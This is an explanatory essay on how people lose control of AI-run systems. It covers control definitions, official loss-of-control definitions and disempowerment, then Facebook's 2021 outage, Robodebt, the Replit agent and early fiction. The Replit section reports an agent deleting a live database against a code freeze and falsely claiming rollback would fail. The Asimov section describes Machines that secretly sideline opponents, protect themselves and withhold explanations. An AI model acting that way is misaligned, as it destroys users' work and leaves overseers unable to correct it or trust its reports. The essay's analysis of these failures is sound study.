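# How humans could be shut out of systems run by advanced AI: scenarios, methods and their influence

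## What it means to be shut out of a machine-run system

People are shut out of a machine-run system when they depend on infrastructure, institutions or a whole economy operated by software and can no longer enter, steer or stop it. This worry is older than the computer. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) refers to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Alan Turing cited when he wrote about machines taking control. Novelists, researchers and government analysts have since explored the idea through scenarios, forecasts and tabletop exercises. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which need not be the likely one. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, that events can support or refute. In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers facing an invented crisis while a facilitator leads the discussion. There have also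 been real incidents, mostly small and short, in which people lost control of a system they relied on.

### A town's water supply

An invented town of 20,000 people gets its water from a reservoir. The water passes through a treatment works and up to a tank on a hill, then runs down to the taps. Sensors measure the tank's level, the pressure in the mains and the amount of chlorine. Every few seconds, software uses these readings to calculate which pumps to run and how much chlorine to add. Four engineers watch from a control room. The town council sets the system's purpose, which is to supply safe water at a price people can pay, with enough pressure for the fire hoses.

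The water utility's engineers may be unable to see what is happening because their screens go blank or, worse, keep showing yesterday's figures while the software uses live ones. They may see that the tank is draining overnight to serve a factory but be unable to stop it, because only the software supplier's accounts can overrule the schedule. Or the software may accept their order but the pump doesn't start, because a cable has failed and the utility removed the hand-operated valves years ago to save money. People can also be shut out when the machinery is working properly. The council may be unable to agree whether the factory or the houses come first in a dry summer, or it may agree and then discover that a twenty-year contract has fixed the software's targets.

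In most of these cases the taps could go on running for months, and few residents would notice that anything had changed.

Access is the practical ability to enter a system, read its state and send it instructions. Control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. An engineer who holds every password to a town's water system has access, but no control if the pumps are too small for a heatwave. A councillor who has never seen the control room shares in control if the system reliably does what the council votes for. Influence is weaker than control and means any effect a person or group has on an outcome, as when a resident's complaint gets the pressure raised in one street. People are excluded from a system when they depend on it but have lost access to it or influence over it. A stranger three counties away is not excluded, even though he cannot log in to the pumps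 either, because he does not depend on them.

Delegation means handing a decision to a machine while keeping the power to take it back. The council delegated when it let software schedule the pumps, and it probably gets more of what it wants as a result, since no engineer can retune a waterworks every few seconds. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, argues more generally that AI with the right goals could increase people's effective control over their situation, and that refusing to hand decisions to it could be a grave mistake. That is plausible for the town as long as the council can still take the job back. The council can lose that power without anyone deciding to give it up, for instance when the last engineer who has run the works by hand retires. People are "out of the loop" when they no longer take part in a decision before it takes effect. The four engineers are out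 of the loop on every pump start by choice, which does not by itself shut anyone out.

### What control requires

The definition of control used above comes from *Reframing AI Loss of Control* by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), who complain that even long discussions of losing control seldom define control. They define a goal as a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states. The goal has to be plausibly attainable, and success has to be reliable, which rules out winning a lottery. Reaching the goal must also require some action, so nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway.

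In this definition of control, the entity is whoever sets the goals, and the system is whatever the entity uses to reach them. In the town, the council is the entity, and the system consists of software, pumps, pipes and engineers. Formally, a function f(g, s) takes a goal g and a system s and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. The council controls a goal g if it has some system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. Control of one goal therefore doesn't imply control of another, so the council may control the purity of the town's water without controlling its price.

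Chin and colleagues then name four requirements, and the troubles of the waterworks fall under them fairly neatly.

The entity must be able to set goals and change them later. A deadlocked council does not meet this condition, nor does one bound by a twenty-year contract. An entity that cannot change a minor goal can fail to achieve a major one. Suppose a water main bursts and the software, under a fixed instruction to keep the tank nine-tenths full, pumps the reservoir out through the break. A small change to the instruction would save the water supply, but nobody can make it.

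The system must also have a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening by which it pursues a goal. Blank screens are a failure of sensing, and a dead cable is a failure of intervention. Safety engineers cut this more finely. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) works through four possibilities, which in the town would look like this:

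- The chlorine reading is correct and the software still adds too little.
- The software adds too little because the reading is wrong or late.
- The software sends the right command and the valve sticks.
- The valve opens as ordered, but the water does not respond as expected, perhaps because of a pollutant that nobody had planned for.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, draw on the same engineering tradition, in which a controller acts on a process through actuators and receives feedback from sensors. They stress that danger can arise even when every component behaves as its makers intended.

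The taps keep running partly because the town's water system has two control loops, one inside the other. Software controls the pumps in the inner loop, and people control the software in the outer one. Shutting people out breaks the outer loop, but the inner loop may keep working perfectly, so people don't get the most obvious warning, a dry tap.

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby argued in 1956 that a system needs enough capacity to counteract whatever disturbances its surroundings produce, an idea called requisite variety. Capacity depends on speed as well as size. Four engineers can deal with one fault but not with forty at once, and a weekly inspection is no use against a leak that empties the tank in a day. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. If someone has capped the town's pumps at 70 per cent of their power to save electricity, the pumps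 won't meet demand in the heatwave, even though they could at full power.

The remaining requirement is that the goals of the parts serve the goals of the whole. If the supplier earns a bonus for cutting the electricity bill, its software may lower the water pressure at night, when a fire brigade might need it. The council would then miss its target even though every subsystem was meeting the one it had been set.

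These last two requirements conflict. Strict limits on what the software may do keep it in line with the council's wishes but leave it fewer ways to respond to an emergency. The categories can also overlap. Chin and colleagues interpret the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as both a shortage of capacity, because a rubber seal could not cope with the cold, and a conflict of goals, because NASA was under pressure to launch often.

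### Losing control with no machine in charge

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without AI gaining it, whereas much writing on the subject treats control as passing from one to the other. People lose control whenever one of the four requirements fails, and AI can cause that failure by disruption alone. Their clearest example is fabricated evidence. A fake takes almost no effort to generate but a great deal to check, so fakes can overwhelm a court even if no AI system runs it. In the town, thousands of machine-written fault reports could overwhelm the four engineers in the same way.

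People can also lose the skills they would need to take over from a machine. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They then solved 57 per cent of the test problems, against 73 per cent among people who had never had the assistant. The paper also cites a closer parallel to running a treatment works, a study in which endoscopists became worse at finding precancerous growths after continuous use of AI. Given these results, it would be unwise to assume that a utility's staff could take over the pumps by hand, though neither result shows that they couldn't.

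Several groups can also lose control at once. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that three companies accounted for 88 per cent of business use of large language models through programming interfaces. One failure could therefore affect many otherwise unrelated firms.

The definition is so broad that it covers a broken thermostat and a lorry skidding on a wet road, and its inventors accept that losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time. Other writers object that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. Chin and colleagues grant that absolute control is impossible, but reply that a shepherd and a dog can move a flock where they want it without commanding each sheep. That seems right, and it applies to the councillor too. But it means that "people lost control" is not very informative unless we specify which people, over which goal, and for how long.

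### How official definitions differ

Policy documents use "loss of control" more narrowly, for AI systems operating outside anyone's control. They disagree about whether control could be regained.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task), counts as loss of control only cases in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps. The newer wording makes clear that a case counts even if control could be regained at ruinous expense, which the older wording left uncertain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its whole scheme for responding to such events on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It adds that an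 irreversible loss need not end in extinction, since people might live on indefinitely at the margins of a world they do not run.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does not require a loss of control to last. Its definition, which Barrett and colleagues quote in full, covers the dangers that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" an AI model. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can show it another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date when enforcement of the underlying rules would begin.

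Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that a coding assistant that wiped a company's database against instructions would meet the European definition, read literally, but fall far short of the international one. They doubt that the drafters meant the definition to be read literally. The code lists loss of control among "systemic" risks, which must have a significant impact on the European market and be able to spread at scale.

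The International AI Safety Report uses "access" to mean the channels through which an AI system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or a cloud account. Access in this sense is one of three features of a deployment that affect how dangerous it is, along with the permissions the system holds and the importance of whatever it is connected to. The term does not cover people's access to the system, which the town's engineers can lack entirely even when the software has complete access to the pumps.

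### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues set out to replace a yes-or-no definition with one that has degrees. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They placed each scenario on two axes: severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the chain of harm once it has begun.

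| Degree | What it covers | Scenarios, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | 4, all human extinction |

Damage of about $1.4 billion separates deviation from bounded loss. This figure is a United States government threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. In one bounded-loss scenario, which resembles the waterworks case, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the machines offline, and recovery is slow.

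The degrees are useful as vocabulary, but the measurement behind them is weaker than the two axes suggest. Stix and colleagues used economic damage as a proxy for severity, on a logarithmic scale calculated as 100 × log(damage) ÷ log($550 trillion), which already puts the $1.4 billion threshold at 62 out of 100. The scenarios contained too little detail to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same figure for both severity and persistence. The chart therefore cannot represent a permanent exclusion that does little economic damage, such as that of a town whose taps still run but whose council no longer has a say. Stix and colleagues also left human disempowerment out of scope, as too uncertain for their method.

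### Forms of disempowerment

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024), a philosophical paper, is a better guide to what such a town has lost. It distinguishes three conditions. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach also has power over a team, but the players have agreed to it, so nobody would call them disempowered. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build a decent life, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

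Bales's distinctions concern humanity as a whole, but they also apply to a town whose water is rationed by software. Residents live under domination if they must obey whatever rationing the software imposes and have no way to make it respond to their interests. They suffer incapacitation if water runs so short that ordinary life breaks down. If the supply is excellent but they have no part in deciding whether the town grows, or for whom, they are disenfranchised, though they may be quite comfortable. Bales describes a larger version of this last case, in which people keep the Earth and flourish there while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy without consulting them, and leaves it partly open whether that counts as disempowerment.

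The paper also argues that AI becoming powerful does not by itself mean that people will become powerless. It distinguishes power over others, which requires someone to dominate, from power to do things, which one party can gain without another losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains the second kind of power, and so do the patients. The usual arguments that AI will seek power concern this second kind, so they need further premises to show that anyone will lose out. One such premise is that some AI systems will have goals so large and far-reaching that they never have enough resources. Another is that force will serve those goals better than trade. Bales considers the existing arguments for such premises speculative and regards the matter as unsettled.

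### Speed, and who does the excluding

A town can lose control of its waterworks overnight, when somebody changes the passwords, or over twenty years, as staff retire and the town renews contracts and makes sensible savings, with no clear date when the loss happened. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the slow version to whole societies. It uses the term for the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace human participation.

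In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human oversight, while in passive loss, people stop exercising it. Either kind could be sudden or slow. A supplier's bankruptcy could shut the engineers out overnight without the software doing anything unusual, and an AI system could in principle work against its overseers for years. The International AI Safety Report confines its chapter on loss of control to the active kind and discusses some of the passive kind separately, under human autonomy, whereas the Singapore Consensus includes both in one definition.

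If the company that owns the software keeps the passwords and the town cannot get in, the residents are in much the same position as if the software had locked them out by itself. The international definition does not count this as a loss of control, because someone still controls the system. Bales likewise sets aside cases in which a group of people uses AI to seize power over everybody else. Chin and colleagues include such cases, since a government can use AI to strengthen its own control at the expense of its citizens'. The distinction matters most for the remedy. The town can use courts, elections or withheld payment against an owner, but none of these works on a program that nobody commands. A real case may combine the two, with an owner who holds the passwords but no longer understands the software.

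Cases differ in who is shut out, what they are shut out of, how it happened, and whether they can get back in and what that would take. In the town with the changed passwords, the engineers lost control of the pump schedule when their login was revoked, and they can get it back, probably within a day, if the supplier answers the phone. In the town that let its last hand operators retire, two decades of cost-cutting shut everyone out of the entire works, and getting back in depends on whether anyone can still teach the job.

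## Three recorded cases: Facebook's 2021 outage, Robodebt and the Replit deletion

The first two cases did not involve advanced AI. Facebook's outage began with a faulty maintenance command, and Robodebt, an Australian scheme to reclaim welfare payments, used arithmetic that a clerk could do by hand. Both cases are useful because engineers, judges and a public inquiry have documented how each went wrong. In the third case, an AI coding agent deleted a user's live database in July 2025. A coding agent is a system that writes software and runs commands by itself.

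### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook's data centres communicate over the backbone, a private network of tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. Engineers often take part of it offline to mend a line or update a router. Facebook (2021) explained the day after the outage that engineers were doing such routine work when a command meant to measure the backbone's available capacity cut every connection in it. A bug had stopped the company's audit tool, which was designed to catch dangerous commands, from blocking the command.

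That separated the data centres from one another and from the internet. It also caused a second failure, in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address of a machine. Facebook keeps its own DNS records on name servers in smaller buildings, and these servers advertise their location to other networks. The company had programmed them to withdraw the advertisements if they lost contact with the data centres, since that is normally a sign of a bad connection. The rule makes sense when one site has a fault, but on 4 October every site lost contact at once, so all of them withdrew their advertisements. The name servers were still running, but other networks could no longer find them.

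Engineers would normally have diagnosed and fixed the fault remotely, but the remote connection ran over the network that had failed, and many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. Facebook also had "out-of-band" access, a separate route into the machines for use when the main network is down. That failed too, and the company did not explain why in its account of the outage.

This is a circular dependence, because the means of repairing the network relied on the network itself. A town's water utility would have the same problem if it kept the hand-wheel for its main valve behind an electronic door whose lock ran on the same software as the pumps. The arrangement can go unnoticed for years, because the door stays shut only when the software fails, which is when staff need the wheel. In the terms used by Chin and colleagues, Facebook's engineers lost two parts of the control loop together,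 the ability to sense what was wrong and the ability to intervene.

Facebook broke the circle by sending engineers to its data centres. The buildings are designed to be hard to enter, and the routers inside are hard to modify even with physical access, so the engineers had to go through special security procedures before they could start work. A New York Times report, carried by the NZ Herald, adds that digital badges stopped opening offices and conference rooms, and that security engineers could not get to server areas. However, the report was written before the cause was known, and Facebook's account does not mention badges. Saying that the network failure locked engineers out of their own server rooms may therefore oversimplify what happened, though badge readers that depend on the network could plausibly have added to the delay.

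Martinho and Strickx of the internet company Cloudflare, which observed the outage from outside, report in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that the name facebook.com became unavailable at about 15:50 UTC and returned at about 21:20, five and a half hours later. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected a fault in their own equipment.

After restoring the backbone, Facebook's staff brought services back in stages. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and switching everything back on at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Staff had practised for this kind of recovery in "storm" drills, in which they deliberately take a service or a whole region offline, but they had never practised losing the entire backbone.

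Facebook defended its strict access controls, arguing that better everyday security is worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. Outside experts quoted in Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* were more critical. Fred Cohen, a security consultant, said that "no single act should have this level of consequence" and called the company negligent. He was judging from the published account, but that account is enough to support his objection, since a single audit tool was the only safeguard against one bad command causing a worldwide outage. His objection is also compatible with Facebook's defence, because a company can keep strict access controls and still require a second check before such a command runs.

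The outage shut out users as well as engineers. Samir Munir, who runs a food-delivery business in Delhi, took orders through WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, and told the New York Times that his whole business was down. Users like him could switch to another messaging service if their customers did too, but they could only wait for the repair.

### Robodebt: a debt by division

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits through its Centrelink programme, ran Robodebt between 2015 and 2019. The law based a person's benefit on what they actually earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held employers' reports of earnings over longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided the reported sum evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging. It then compared the result with what the person had declared at the time and treated a shortfall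 in the declared amount as evidence of overpayment.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year (all sums here are in Australian dollars), then stops work to study and claims a benefit for the other half. In this simplified example the benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200.

- While she is on the benefit she earns nothing, so she is entitled to the full $500 a fortnight and owes nothing.
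- Her employer reports 13 × $2,000 = $26,000 for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 each.
- On an income of $1,000 she would be entitled to only $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $100.
- The system therefore counts an overpayment of $400 in each of her 13 fortnights on the benefit, or $5,200 in all. A 10 per cent penalty brings the demand to $5,720.

Deanna Amato, who brought a test case against the scheme, was in much the same position. She had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student payment, The Conversation reported. Averaging is reliable only for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the period, and many people on benefits have casual jobs with changing hours. Averaging could also err in a recipient's favour. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation by the acting ombudsman, who handles complaints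 about government, reports that nobody knew how often it erred in either direction because the department had done no modelling.

### How the burden of proof moved

The department had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. According to Glenn, this turned up roughly 300,000 mismatches a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. An officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, use legal powers to get pay details from the employer. Under Robodebt, the department planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17 and stopped asking employers for pay details. Recipients had to disprove the averaged figure or accept a debt.

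Many could not. The demands went back five years or more, but the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. Letters went to old addresses, and some people first heard of their debt from a collection agency. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people towards the website.

Even a careful answer could produce a false debt. The website asked people to confirm their employer's figure, and a security guard whom Glenn calls Mr S did so because the annual total was right, not knowing that the system would then average it. He received a demand for $3,777.43, which the department cut to zero after he asked for a reassessment and updated his income details. Ms D had payslips and a diary of her hours but could not work out how to enter them. She asked online for a reassessment of her $2,203.24 debt and learned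 by text message at two the next morning that the decision stood. An officer later looked at her payslips and reduced the debt to $332.21.

So people could not contest a decision in any way that was likely to work. They had access to the website, and many used it, but they had little influence over the decisions.

The software was only partly to blame. Before the online system was ready, staff applied the same method by hand to 100,000 mismatches, so the false debts came from the rule and the officials who chose it. Automation made the rule easy to apply to hundreds of thousands of people and removed the officer who might have noticed that a student had no wages.

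### Four years to stop it

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them.

Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and some won because the tribunal found that averaging alone cannot prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Glenn's investigation did not stop the scheme either. He criticised the letters and the website but was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. Ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was sound.

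A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand documents, reported in July 2023. Its overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, yet the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. The commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also found that the ombudsman's office, the tribunal and other checks had not effectively stopped the scheme. Officials had given the ombudsman a false explanation of their legal advice.

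Robodebt ended after two recipients, one of them Amato, took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt to nil in the hope of avoiding a ruling. But it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion, which went against averaging. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, and in 2020 it announced refunds.

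Compensation has taken longer. The court approved a $112 million settlement in 2021, when the judge saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of new documents, which recipients used to reopen the case. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) approved up to $548.5 million more in June 2026, with the last individual payments due by the end of July 2028. The news agency AAP put the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, compared with the $1.7 billion that the budget package that launched Robodebt was supposed to save.

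Some of the loss is permanent. The new settlement covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) included a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only "in principle". Published rules would have exposed the income averaging early. A path to review already formally existed, but it failed because one person's successful challenge did not change how the next person's case was handled.

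### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a service in which users describe the software they want in ordinary language and an AI agent builds it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying it out in July 2025 when the agent deleted his live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. He wrote on SaaStr that he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

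When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent falsely replied that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually, and The Stack quotes a description of the rollback function that includes "any database changes". If he had believed the agent and given up, its false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion.

The agent also generated an apology that attributed the deletion to panic, and news reports repeated the word. The word explains very little, because a language model asked to account for an error will produce a plausible account, which is not a record of the cause. Like Facebook's engineers, though on a smaller scale, Lemkin relied on the system that had done the damage for information about it. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

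It is clearer how the agent was able to delete the data. It could write to the database that held Lemkin's live data, because the same database was used for trying out changes. Lemkin had assumed the two were separate. Only his instructions to the agent protected the data. He lost control even though he could log in and type throughout.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss a project without changing it. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Lemkin would receive compensation and that the separation would reach all users within weeks. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. A read-only copy is a much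 stronger safeguard than a warning in capitals because it does not depend on the agent following instructions.

The evidence for the Replit case is weaker than for the other two. It consists largely of Lemkin's posts and the company's replies, and includes no independent investigation.

### Who could put things right

| Who was excluded | From what | How | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's engineers | Their own network | Repair tools depended on the network that had failed | Went to the data centres; hours |
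| Facebook's users | Messages, customers and sales | Dependence on one company's services | Waited for the engineers |
| Robodebt recipients | An effective challenge to a debt | Burden of proof, missing records, appeals that changed only one case | Courts and a public inquiry; years |
| Replit's user | Control of his live data | An agent able to write to the database, then false advice about recovery | Manual recovery; the company changed the product |

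Recovery was fastest where the people who were shut out also owned the system and knew how to repair it. Facebook's engineers needed only their employer's permission, while Robodebt's recipients had to persuade a government that could have stopped the scheme at any time but chose for years to defend it. Robodebt did by far the most harm of the three, although it was not a loss of control under definitions that require an AI system to operate outside anyone's control.

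All three groups could also turn to something outside the part that had failed. Roads and door keys still worked while Facebook's network was down. Recipients had judges, journalists and lawyers who did not answer to the department. Lemkin had a working rollback function and a following large enough to get a chief executive's attention, which an ordinary customer might not have had. These cases therefore cannot show how people would regain access if the courts, transport and repair crews all depended on the system that had shut them out, a situation that fiction writers have imagined in some detail.

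None of these systems acted to keep people out. Facebook's routers accepted commands once engineers reached them, and the Robodebt debts disappeared when the government cancelled them. According to the public account, the Replit agent gave a wrong answer about the rollback but did nothing to block it. An AI system that acted to prevent its own correction would pose a different problem, and the recovery times in these cases can't tell us how long it would take to regain control.

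Failures are probably also more likely to be fully explained when people keep or regain access to the systems and records involved. Facebook could publish its account because it had its network back, and the Royal Commission could collect more than 958,000 documents because the government still had to hand them over. People who remained shut out of a system would find it much harder to learn what had happened.

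## Three early stories: “The Machine Stops”, “The Evitable Conflict” and “Autofac”

In the recorded cases, people regained control with help from something outside the part that had failed, such as a court or an engineer with a door key. Three short stories, published in 1909, 1950 and 1955, imagine worlds where almost nothing lies outside the system. In each, one system feeds people or runs the whole economy, and nobody can control it any longer. None of these systems sets out to conquer humanity. Each story describes in detail a different obstacle to regaining control.

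### A system nobody understands

In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), humanity lives underground, each person alone in an identical room. People press buttons for food, music, baths and a bed, all supplied by a single worldwide system called the Machine. Vashti, the main character, gives lectures over a video link and rarely leaves her room. She owns one book, the Book of the Machine, which lists the button to press in any situation but doesn't explain how to repair the Machine.

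These people have lost physical abilities, partly through disuse and partly because the authorities kill infants who look likely to grow up strong. When a passenger boarding an airship drops his Book, the floor does not lift it back to him as it would at home. He feels the muscles of his arm and leaves the Book where it fell, and Vashti steps on it.

Technical knowledge disappears less obviously. The Machine's designers left full directions, and each of their successors mastered part of them. But the better people knew their own duties, the less they understood their neighbours', until there was "not one who understood the monster as a whole". This is more plausible than a general decline in intelligence, because it could happen with a competent person in every post. Nobody would be able to tell whether a fault in the music and a fault in the air had the same cause.

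The first fault Vashti notices is a sighing noise in her music. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which handles repairs, and it promises to fix the problem shortly. When nothing changes, she threatens to go to the Central Committee. The repair committee replies that the Central Committee takes no personal complaints and that she must complain through the repair committee, which will forward her complaint in its turn. She asks whether others have complained. The committee refuses to answer because the question is "unmechanical".

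That refusal probably matters more than the delay. A friend of Vashti's hears a jarring noise and has also complained, but nobody outside the committee can count the complaints and see that they are increasing. Robodebt's recipients had a similar difficulty while the tribunal did not publish its decisions, because each seemed to be contesting an isolated mistake.

People eventually get used to the faults and stop complaining. The bathwater stinks, the artificial fruit is mouldy, and Vashti comes to hear the sighs in the music as part of the melody. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster’s ‘The Machine Stops’* (2021) links this to an early remark, about video images that do not convey facial expressions, that humanity had long since accepted the "good enough". On this reading, people had learned to tolerate a poor substitute long before anything broke, so they had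 no clear standard for recognising a breakdown.

Nobody can get used to going without sleep, however. When the beds fail to appear all over the world, people look for a saboteur to punish. The committee then admits that the Mending Apparatus, which is part of the Machine and its only means of correcting faults, itself needs repair. Facebook could send engineers to its data centres, but Forster's characters have nobody to send. The admission calms them, and a famous lecturer tells his audience to wait patiently until the apparatus recovers. A late plan calls for the inhabitants of Sumatra to study the central power station, which is in France.

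The air and light get worse, the communication system fails everywhere at once, and people die in the tunnels. Vashti's door still opens because it works on a simple hinge not connected to the power station, but it leads only to a tunnel full of people as helpless as she is.

The Machine has no hostile aim in any of this. It uses force once, after Vashti's son Kuno climbs an old ventilation shaft to the surface without a permit. The Mending Apparatus, a mass of long white worms, closes the hole and drags him back down, along with brushwood and bundles of fern. By his account, it also kills a woman who came to help him. The ferns suggest that the Apparatus was repairing a leak and took Kuno along with the other loose objects nearby, which would have been no less dangerous for him than a deliberate attack.

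The authorities later abolish the respirators that people need outdoors, and hardly anyone objects. Kuno says that he has seen people living on the surface. In *Technology and the Fleshly Interface in Forster’s “The Machine Stops”*, Seegert (2010) takes this as a sign that the air outside is breathable and that lungs dependent on the Machine can no longer use it. If so, the loss of skill extends to breathing, and restoring the Machine's controls would not undo it.

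Forster is less convincing about why people let things go so far. The Central Committee announces each change but does not cause it, and the narrator blames an "invincible pressure" whose origin nobody knows. At times Forster also writes as though machinery itself were to blame. Seegert objects that the story treats bodily contact as direct contact with reality, although the body is itself a medium between a person and the world. Brincker (2026), in *Thinking Through the Dream of Automation*, argues that automation itself does less harm than the loss of the conditions, including social ones, that help people fit what they experience through machines into a reliable picture of the world. Her account fits the complaints procedure well, since Vashti can call any of the several thousand people she knows but has no reliable way to find out how widespread the faults are.

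### Decisions nobody can check

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in Asimov's collection *I, Robot*, four giant computers called the Machines direct the economy in 2052, one for each region of the Earth. They obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. War and unemployment have ended. Then small errors appear. World Steel produces 20,000 tons too much steel, a Mexican canal falls two months behind schedule, and a Spanish mercury mine misses its targets.

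The losses are trivial, but Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, worries because the Machines should not make errors at all. He takes three possible explanations to Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour.

- The Machines may be faulty. Vincent Silver, research director of the company that makes them, replies that their circuits correct themselves and cannot be in error.
- Somebody may have given them false data. A regional administrator explains that a Machine rejects any figure that clashes with the rest of its data, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. A successful lie would need a whole set of consistent false figures, which he thinks is beyond human ability.
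- Executives may be ignoring the Machines' answers. Byerley settles on this one, because several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He plans to outlaw it.

Calvin rejects the third explanation as well. If an executive disobeys, she argues, his disobedience becomes part of the data for the next problem. The Machine can then estimate how far and in what direction he will depart from its advice, and adjust its next answer so that his disobedience produces the right result. For example, if a manager always makes a tenth less steel than the Machine recommends, it can get 900 tons by recommending 1,000.

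If the Machines, the data and the executives' responses are all in order, the results must be what the Machines intended. Calvin points out that the members of the Society have all done badly. Rama Vrasayana lost his iodine plant after the Machine, without warning him, let a more efficient competitor open in the same city. Francisco Villafranca, the canal's engineer, left after a cave-in. Byerley thought such men were suffering the consequences of disobedience, but Calvin concludes that the Machines were removing them from positions of power.

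She explains the motive by extending the First Law. The Machines work for everyone, so for them the law must forbid harm to humanity rather than to a single human being. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and destroying the Machines would cause the worst disruption, so they must protect themselves first. They also do as little harm as possible to the opponents they displace. Vrasayana, for instance, gets a job with less pay and responsibility at the rival plant.

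The argument is elegant, but the evidence for it is thin. Deseret News (2026), retelling the story, notes that the errors have hurt people associated with the Society more than others. But Byerley looked for members only among the cases he already suspected. Nobody counts how many errors hurt people outside the Society, or how many of its members prospered. Ching Hso-lin, who administers the East, has a more ordinary explanation. The yeast industry that feeds his region has grown twentyfold, and he expects more complicated work to bring more errors. Calvin can dismiss this only because Silver has assured Byerley that the Machines do not err.

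Silver cannot verify that assurance. A team of mathematicians spent years designing an artificial brain, then used it to help design a more complicated one, and so on through ten steps, until no human could check the result. Byerley also asked a Machine to account for the steel error, and it answered, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin thinks the Machine has an explanation but is withholding it because people would be unhappy to learn that they no longer direct their own future. A Machine with nothing to hide might give the same answer, however. Byerley objects that she is guessing, and she agrees.

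Villafranca insisted that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its first answer had differed from the one it gave after the cave-in. A stored copy of the first answer would have shown whether he was right. But the regional administrator cannot find his papers on the case, and he assumes that an engineer in trouble would naturally blame the Machine.

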